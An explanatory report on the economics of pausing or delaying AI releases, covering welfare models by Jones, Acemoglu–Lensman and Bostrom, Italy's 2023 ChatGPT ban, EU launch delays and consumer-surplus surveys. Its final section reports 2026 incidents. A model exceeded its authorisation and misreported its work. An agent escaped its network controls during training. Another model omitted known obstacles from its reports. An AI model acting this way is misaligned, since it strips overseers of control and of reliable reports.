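| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
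|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. On a scale where death scores 0, an average American life today scores 6 and the maximum is 7. Infinite consumption would close that gap, which is one seventh of the maximum. But ordinary growth would close half of it anyway, after discounting, so AI adds only one fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1 per cent.

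This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving mortality raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which by Jones's formula would justify a 26 per cent risk even with no extra growth. A reader who expects AI to cure diseases should therefore accept far more risk than one who expects it to make people richer, even if both think it equally dangerous.

The second model can also be used to estimate the effect of a six-month wait on welfare, although Jones doesn't use it for that. With γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth, the wait lowers expected welfare by about 0.1 per cent, so it breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by roughly one in 1,000. If AI would also halve mortality, the required reduction rises to roughly one in 300. These requirements are stricter than they may look, since the total risk worth accepting for growth alone is only 4.9 per cent.

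Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind its table of best pauses, and said that with new code, pauses are worthwhile for some parameter values.

### Learning while the damage is still avoidable

For harms less extreme than extinction, how long to wait depends on whether people can stop using a technology once they find out that it is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, each sector using it suffers damage that grows with the technology's capability, and some sectors can't switch back. For example, schools may be unable to drop chatbots after discovering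 that pupils learn less with them.

In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Every quiet year is weak evidence that none is coming. After t years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

which is 8.4 per cent after 20 years and 3.3 per cent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

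A sector should switch to the new technology once this year's extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors where it would do the least harm should switch first, and the others should follow as the probability of disaster falls. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, every sector should have switched after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, this takes almost 60 years.

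In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the permanent damage it might do is greater. At the 4 per cent discount rate in the example, a loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth therefore makes permanent damage seven times as costly. It raises the total benefits by the same proportion, but a sector that waits a year gives up only the first and smallest year of them. When the model's formula is solved year by year, the first sectors switch to the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one. But after 30 years, only 14 per cent of sectors should be using the faster-growing technology, compared with 29 per cent for the slower one.

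The result depends on the damage being larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal. The example also assumes that the new technology is no better than the old one at the start, so consumers lose almost nothing by waiting in the early years. GPT-4's users already preferred it to what they had before, so they would have lost more than the example assumes by going without it.

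In this model, the probability of a disaster falls only from 20 per cent to 19.6 over a six-month pause, because people learn about the risk only as time passes. The pause would be worth more only if research sped up this learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They point out that early use might help people learn, which would be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors. In that case, a ban on new models would also slow the discovery of their faults.

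In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A single tax on all users would delay adoption but not change its order, so the most harmful uses could still come early if they are among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone if it permits the less harmful uses at once and bars the others until the technology has proved safer. Consumers would keep most of the benefits that a general pause would postpone, but only if the government can identify the more harmful uses in advance.

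Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many cases, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability doesn't delay releases for consumers, but it works less well when the damage is more than a company can pay.

### People who die while waiting

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it also means more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in six months. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today.

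He supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence that did what people wanted might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, people who wanted to live as long as possible should accept any risk of death below 97 per cent, which is 1 − 40/1,400. If it raised life expectancy to only 60 remaining years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

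Waiting makes sense if safety work lowers the risk quickly enough. Let p be the probability that the launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Rearranging Bostrom's condition, people should keep waiting as long as

p × r > 0.025 × (1 − p) − 0.0007

The left side is the fall in risk from another year's work. The first term on the right is the chance of dying during that year, 1 in 40, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. The last term accounts for the year people live while they wait. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the left side is 0.021 and the right side 0.019, so waiting is worthwhile, but only for eight months. The following waiting times come from a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

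| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when the risk is high and falls slowly, but a short wait is enough when the risk falls very fast. If people discount later years of life by 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait lengthens to 2.6 years, because the centuries they might gain count for less.

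People of different ages should also want different launch dates. By the same formula, with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with 10 years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 should want to wait about four years. Bostrom adds that people who are ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that prioritises the worst off would favour an earlier date.

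He would rather pause once AGI exists than before, because safety researchers could then study the real system instead of weaker ones. He expects their progress to be fast at first and then slow. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for just under four months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent after that. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers both fast periods. By this reasoning, a pause in March 2023 would have been too early, since GPT-4 was not AGI and pausing would have used up some of the public's willingness to wait. But the argument depends on developers knowing when they have reached AGI and stopping before it causes harm.

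The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97 per cent limit also shows how much the measure leaves out. Bostrom's formula gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second. Jones's model also treats the two kinds of risk alike, though he acknowledges that many people would not. Treating them differently could lead to lower limits than his.

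### Where the models differ

| | Jones | Acemoglu and Lensman | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | People alive now and people born later | A household that represents everyone, now and later | People alive now |
| What people learn by waiting | Nothing | Whether a disaster is likely | How to make the launch safer, and in one version whether it is safe |
| Where the risk comes from | Each year of AI-driven growth, or adoption itself | Using the technology when the disaster arrives | The launch |
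| What nobody can undo | Extinction | Adoption, in some sectors | Extinction, and deaths during the wait |

Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for waiting, since extinction then destroys more and a six-month delay matters less. In Jones's model with γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a permanently larger population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare will accept a high risk of extinction to get it. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom's approach observes that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people not yet conceived. If so,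 Bostrom's measure may be closer to how countries decide, whether or not it is the right one.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Suppose that the new model in the earlier example, which adds $12 billion a year for users, has a 5 per cent chance of causing the $3 trillion catastrophe on release, an expected loss of $150 billion. If developers pause for six months and learn nothing, the chance is still 5 per cent when they resume, and users have lost $6 billion. The only gain is that any catastrophe would come six months later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that delay is worth about $2.2 billion, so the pause produces a net loss of about $3.8 billion.

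A longer pause is no better. Over ten years, users would lose $104 billion in present value and gain $39 billion from postponing the expected loss from catastrophe. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, $12 billion a year for ever is worth $400 billion, which is more than the expected loss, so developers should release the model at once. If the chance of catastrophe were above 13 per cent, the expected loss would exceed $400 billion and they should never release it. If developers learn nothing while they wait, no delay is better than both releasing at once and never releasing. Bostrom likewise finds that, without safety progress, the best choice is always to launch immediately or never.

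The six-month pause breaks even if developers learn enough during it to lower the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to about 4.87. A pause can also be worthwhile if it only reveals how dangerous the model is, because developers can then cancel a release that looks too risky. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and to wait longer after failures. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. In another they shorten the wait by two years and raise the risk slightly. A fixed six-month pause would lose the benefit of adjusting the wait to test results unless developers were free to extend it.

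In the example, all the danger comes from releasing the new model, which is called a step risk or transition risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs this against state risk, which builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Suppose models already on sale carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of the same $3 trillion catastrophe, and the next model would end this danger by helping companies repair their software. A six-month pause then adds $15 billion in expected harm, more than twice what users lose by waiting. If the next model would not end the danger, people face it with or without a pause. The effect of a pause on safety therefore depends on whether more capable models would protect people from existing ones, which developers may not know until they have built the new models.

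### Whether a pause can be undone

Acemoglu and Lensman's model favours caution because a sector that waits can always switch next year, but one that switches may be unable to switch back. Bostrom doubts that waiting is so easy to reverse, since people who die during a pause can't be brought back and a government might keep extending a pause that it meant to be short. The officials in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another delay, and each time the launch date arrives, it may feel too soon to them.

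The 2023 letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum but no maximum. It listed human cloning among the technologies that society had already paused, and that pause has lasted for decades. A fixed end date would limit what consumers could lose, but it would also let developers resume regardless of what the research had found. A better rule might end the pause on a set date unless the regulator published evidence for extending it.

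### Chips that pile up

A pause in training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. The computing used for training has been growing about fourfold a year, so after a six-month pause, developers could start their next training run with twice as much. Bostrom warns that such an overhang could lead to a sudden jump in capability, which may be riskier than steady progress because people would have had less time to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause would last until consumer hardware could run dangerous models, which nobody could then control.

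Stockpiled computing would also shorten the wait for consumers. If the first model after the pause were as good as the one they would have had without it, they would lose only the months in between. Stockpiling would therefore reduce both what consumers lose from a pause and how much safety it provides.

One reply is that developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, and six months of extra chips wouldn't replace that experience. A regulator could also limit the size of the first runs after a pause, so that capability rises in steps that researchers can test. Stopping developers from buying chips would be harder, because they order so far ahead that most of the chips due during a six-month pause would arrive anyway. Developers could use those chips for safety research or to serve customers. Existing models might then become cheaper or have higher usage limits, which would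 partly make up for the wait.

### Developers that don't pause

The other common objection is that developers outside the pause will catch up. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six. After three months the rival has caught up, and after six it is three months ahead. The pause has delayed the most advanced model by only three months, and a less careful company may now be building it. Consumers lose little, because they can switch to the rival. Bostrom calls this kind of pause "burning a lead", and likes it because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. He also notes that the leaders are only a few months apart, so the leader has little lead to use up.

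A ceiling at GPT-4's level would instead have let developers below it keep training until they reached it, while OpenAI stood still. That would have been good for competition, since consumers would have had more models of similar quality to choose from. It might have been bad for safety after the pause, because developers tend to race harder when they know they are close together. But if every developer had stopped at the ceiling, the pause would still have delayed the most advanced model by the full six months. Gan's estimates also show that a common rule lowers the risk far more than one company slowing down alone.

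The signatories wanted the six-month pause to include all key developers and to be verifiable. A government can bind companies at home, but Bostrom expects some of the work to move abroad or continue in secret, or to move into military projects if the rule exempts national security. An international agreement would leave fewer places for the work to move, but it would need strict enforcement and could be hard to end. The 2026 calls for a slowdown face the same difficulty.

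Bostrom sees more hope in a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when they get close to building dangerous systems. Both countries would suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle. It is easier to verify that a data centre is idle than that it is doing only permitted work. But if those centres also run models for the public, shutting them down would take away services people already have. To spare consumers that loss, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use.

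## Italy's ChatGPT ban and late launches in Europe

Developers did not pause in 2023, but Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks that spring while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Several other AI products have launched in the European Union months later than in the United States. Researchers have used the Italian ban to measure how programmers' output and companies' share prices changed. Neither measures consumer surplus, and the best estimates of that come from American surveys that ask people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI.

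### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against OpenAI. The Garante relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That article allows a regulator to limit or ban the processing of personal data.

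*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the regulator's four findings. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. The order covered only data processing, but OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March.

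The regulator, Garante Privacy, set its terms for ending the ban in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It asked for nine changes, seven of them by the end of April. OpenAI had to explain how it trained on personal data and let people object to this use. It also had to correct or delete false information about people and ask users in Italy for their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

Italians gained these changes but lost ChatGPT for four weeks. The changes improved privacy and gave children a little protection, although a child could get past the age check by lying. They did nothing about catastrophic risk, so the ban is evidence about what people lose without AI, but not about how much safety a pause would provide. The regulator said the changes gave new rights to people across Europe. If so, other Europeans gained from the ban without losing ChatGPT.

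The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court found that Italy had no right to judge the company. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

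### Programmers' output

Two economists at Monash University compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,200 users and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban. That figure covers only software releases (finished versions that other people can install) by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, about 24 in 1,000 of these programmers published a release. The ban reduced that by 12, with a margin of error from about 2 to 22. Three broader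 measures of their activity showed no clear change, and the effect on releases was no longer detectable over the next three working days.

A year later, the economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, produced more without ChatGPT. The share of them who recorded any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 23.4 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. The rise in accepted changes was the most robust result after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

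They suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. In one test they cite, 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were incorrect. They also accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. The result applies to a chatbot of early 2023, so it is weak evidence about the effect of losing the much better coding models of 2026.

A third study, *Beyond Code* (2025), finds that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban. The three results differ so much partly because the studies count different things as output, and none of them shows how much programmers valued ChatGPT. Someone who needs more effort to write the same code is worse off, but their GitHub activity stays the same. A beginner who gets more done without ChatGPT may still prefer to have it. The data also leave out people who used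 ChatGPT to write letters, plan meals or study.

### How workarounds affect the estimates

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week they averaged 21 points above what Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent. These figures don't measure how many people reached ChatGPT this way.

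Workarounds make the measured effect smaller than the effect of losing access completely. If a fifth of Italian developers had kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, a measured fall of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of 10.9 per cent among the rest. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's Bard as a remaining alternative, but Google had not yet opened it to users in the EU.

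The ban's short duration could bias the estimates in either direction. A longer ban might do more harm per week, because people can put off some tasks for a week but not for a year. Or it might do less, because people only have to set up a VPN or find another tool once.

### Share prices

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and Britain of similar size, profitability and industry. They classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to ChatGPT, because it could do or speed up many of their employees' tasks. During the ban, the highly exposed Italian companies' shares returned 8.7 per cent less than would be expected from the returns of their foreign matches and of less exposed companies. Other measures of exposure gave gaps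 of 6.8 to 9.2 per cent.

A month without a useful tool can't easily explain a loss of 8.7 per cent. If a company's shares are worth 20 years of its profits, losing a month's profit should lower their value by one part in 240, or about 0.4 per cent. Investors must have feared much longer restrictions, or other news must have moved the shares. The exposed companies had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues think may reflect lasting doubts about regulation. If they are right, most of the loss was a response to possible future rules. The estimates also give large companies more weight, so unrelated news about a few of them could have affected the result.

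The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. Young companies did worse than old ones, and small companies worse than large ones, by about 7 per cent in each case. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was helping small companies compete, so the ban may have protected established ones. In that case, some shareholders gained what others lost, as with business stealing.

Share prices reflect expected profits, which can change independently of consumer surplus. If a translation agency passes all its savings from ChatGPT on to its clients, a ban costs the clients money and leaves the agency's profits unchanged. If the ban protects a large company from a cheaper rival, the company's shares may rise because its customers will pay more.

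In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same team (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Their forecasts also became less accurate. The ban therefore affected some professionals even though workarounds were available, and investors lost some information. The study doesn't put a value on that loss.

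### Products that reached the EU late

In Italy, a regulator acted against a product people already had. More often, companies have launched products elsewhere first and kept Europeans waiting.

| Product | First public launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Just under 4 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Almost 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
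| Apple's Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |

When Google opened Bard, its chatbot, to more than 180 countries in May 2023, it left out the EU and said it would expand in line with local regulations. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Google's use of personal data in the EU, said Google had planned to launch there that week but had not supplied an assessment of the privacy risks. Before the EU launch in July, Google gave users more information and more control over their data, and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months. Most Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so they lost only what Bard would have offered beyond ChatGPT.

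Meta blamed the regulator more directly. In June 2024 the Irish commission asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, but said that without those posts it could offer only a second-rate assistant and would not launch Meta AI in Europe yet. The commission had not banned the assistant. When Meta AI arrived, it ran on a model that Meta had not trained on those posts, and at first it could chat but not make pictures. Some of the wait was therefore Meta's own choice, since it could offer a version without the disputed data.

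In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. This competition law requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with theirs, which Apple said could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition. The Act allows a company to take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the integrity of its devices. That weakens Apple's argument, although the company could not be sure in advance which steps regulators would accept.

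Apple's five-month delay made no difference to many Europeans, because Apple Intelligence first worked only in English, and the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions came out worldwide at the same time as the European launch. Apple did not announce any added safety protection for European users. It again cited the Digital Markets Act when it delayed Live Translation, which lets people hear a conversation translated through their headphones, by three months, saying it needed extra engineering work to comply. The law would benefit consumers by giving them more choice of compatible products, so they wait for one company's features in order to have more competition later.

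Nobody has measured what Europeans lost through these delays. Judging the loss by the length of the delays would overstate it, because people had other AI tools and some features didn't yet work in their language. The company's stated reason for a delay is also weak evidence of a rule's effect, since a company that wants looser rules benefits from blaming the current ones.

### What people would want for giving up AI

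Economists can measure consumer surplus directly by offering people money to stop using a service. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) developed this approach for digital goods, many of which are free and so hardly appear in national income. Someone who refuses $50 to give up a service for a month, but would accept $60, gets between $50 and $60 of surplus from it. Subscribers would also save the subscription price, so the payment they ask for measures their gain beyond that price.

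Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024 (newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Slides by Collis show the calculation: 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months. Developers' American revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for that amount. The share who refused at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average value per user.

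| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value at $183 billion a year in July 2026, after another survey of 2,000 people. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, but more people were using AI.

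The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half of users would give it up for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500. Regular use is the strongest predictor of valuing AI highly. The median was 52 cents in a smaller survey in December 2024, so the typical Italian user probably lost little in April 2023, when the tools were newer and weaker.

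The totals depend heavily on the $500 limit. From the published average and median for March 2026, the share of users who would refuse a payment of p dollars works out at about

1 / (1 + (p/11.48)^0.41)

With a limit of $200 instead of $500, this curve would give an average of about $65 and a national total of $90 billion a year. With a limit of $1,000, it would give about $200 and $280 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative because it ignores any value above that amount. But the curve implies that about 18 per cent of users would refuse $500, more than the 12 per cent who did, so it may overstate how much the keenest users value AI.

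The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody in the AI surveys had to stop using anything. In an earlier Facebook experiment, participants knew they might really have to give up the service and receive the money, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. The AI surveys also asked people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A freelance designer might ask for a lot of money because she would fall behind her competitors, but she would lose less if they all lost AI together. Other errors could make the estimates too low. People may forget the AI built into search engines and customer service, and they may lose more than 12 times as much by giving up AI for a year as by giving it up for a month.

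The surveys also help estimate how much users would lose from higher prices. If a cap on developers let them charge $20 a month more for every AI tool, the curve implies that more than half of users would stop using AI. Users would lose about $15 billion a year, counting both the extra paid by those who stayed and the value lost by those who stopped. That estimate is probably too high, because people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it.

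### A month's loss and a month's wait

In March 2026, losing every AI tool for a month would have cost 115.3 million American users $124.50 each, or $14.4 billion. If a new model made the tools 5 per cent more valuable and developers released it a month late, users would still have their existing tools. They would miss out on the extra $6.23 each, or $718 million in total, which is one-twentieth of the cost of losing every tool.

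Even if the improvement were much bigger, users would still lose far less from a month's delay to better models than from a month without AI. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month. If better models caused the whole rise, and all of those improvements had arrived a month late, users would have lost about $3.1 billion, roughly a fifth of what they would lose in a month without AI. Some of the rise probably came from people learning to use the tools, which a delay to new models would not have prevented.

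By the earlier break-even test, going a month without AI is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $3 trillion disaster by at least one in 210. Delaying the 5 per cent improvement by a month is worthwhile if it lowers that probability by at least one in 4,200. Both figures count only American users' losses.

Consumers would usually lose much less if one developer's product disappeared than if all of them did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that people who use several AI tools don't value AI significantly more than otherwise similar people who use one, and that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude value it about equally. This suggests that most people could switch without losing much, although the survey did not ask about giving up a single tool. The $14.4 billion is the loss from a complete shutdown. Italy's ban was much milder because it removed only one product and people could get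 around it.

The surveys probably underestimate the value of a new model, and so what consumers lose when its release is delayed. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though developers kept releasing better models. New users may have had less need for AI than existing ones, which would lower the average even if nobody valued it less. People may also take a while to find uses for a new ability, so surveys taken soon after a release would miss some of its value.

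## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: releases restricted or cancelled

Privacy and competition law had delayed AI products in Europe, but in 2026 developers also held models back because of what the models could do or how they behaved. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra without its strongest cybersecurity functions, and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Most consumers probably lost little, because they could use something almost as good, but security researchers and small software makers had more to lose.

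| Model | Who received it | When | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | From April 2026 | Attackers could misuse its cybersecurity skills |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying customers, without the strongest cyber functions | From 3 September 2026 | It had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | Planned for October 2026, cancelled in September | It exceeded its authority and did not report its work accurately |

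### What the developers decided

Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners early access to Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers could have used the model to look for the same flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out a simulated break-in to a computer network from start to finish.

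OpenAI's safety rules put a model at the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days. The version on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but subscribers who never make such requests lost almost nothing apart from a few days' wait.

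GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests it sometimes continued a project without asking permission. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

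The cyber restrictions mainly protect people who are not the developer's customers. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers too, since a model that misreports its work harms whoever relies on the report. Suppose the model would have been worth $10 a month more to a user than GPT-6 Astra, but had a 1 per cent chance each month of doing something unauthorised that cost the user $1,000. The expected damage, also $10 a month, would cancel the benefit. Withdrawing a faulty product protects all its customers from the fault whatever rivals do, even though one developer's restraint does little to slow a race.

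OpenAI also paused training, first stopping part of it for two weeks in August. On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI had meant to work offline got round its network controls during a training run and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to Mint, the company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. As under the pause proposed in 2023, customers kept their existing models, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the pauses will delay later ones.

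On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much safety customers gained by waiting.

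### One model with two levels of safeguards

A developer can also sell one model in two versions, so that most customers don't have to wait. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says its two September 2026 products are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is limited to users Anthropic has approved for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work billed by the token.

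Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. If all the blocked requests were in those two fields, about three-quarters of the ones Fable 5.1 blocked were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

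Suppose an answer from Opus is worth 80 per cent as much as one from Fable, and Fable blocks one in 100 of a typical user's requests. That user loses 0.2 per cent of Fable's value, compared with 20 per cent if Anthropic had held back the whole model. A security tester who has half of her requests blocked loses 10 per cent, or much more if Opus can't do the work at all.

The arrangement depends on safeguards that attackers can't get round, because the model on sale still has the dangerous abilities. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to make it break its rules, and OpenAI tightened its limits on high-risk requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company admits that this hinders some legitimate research into security flaws. It also says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra to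 customers doing the security work they still allow.

### A head start for defenders

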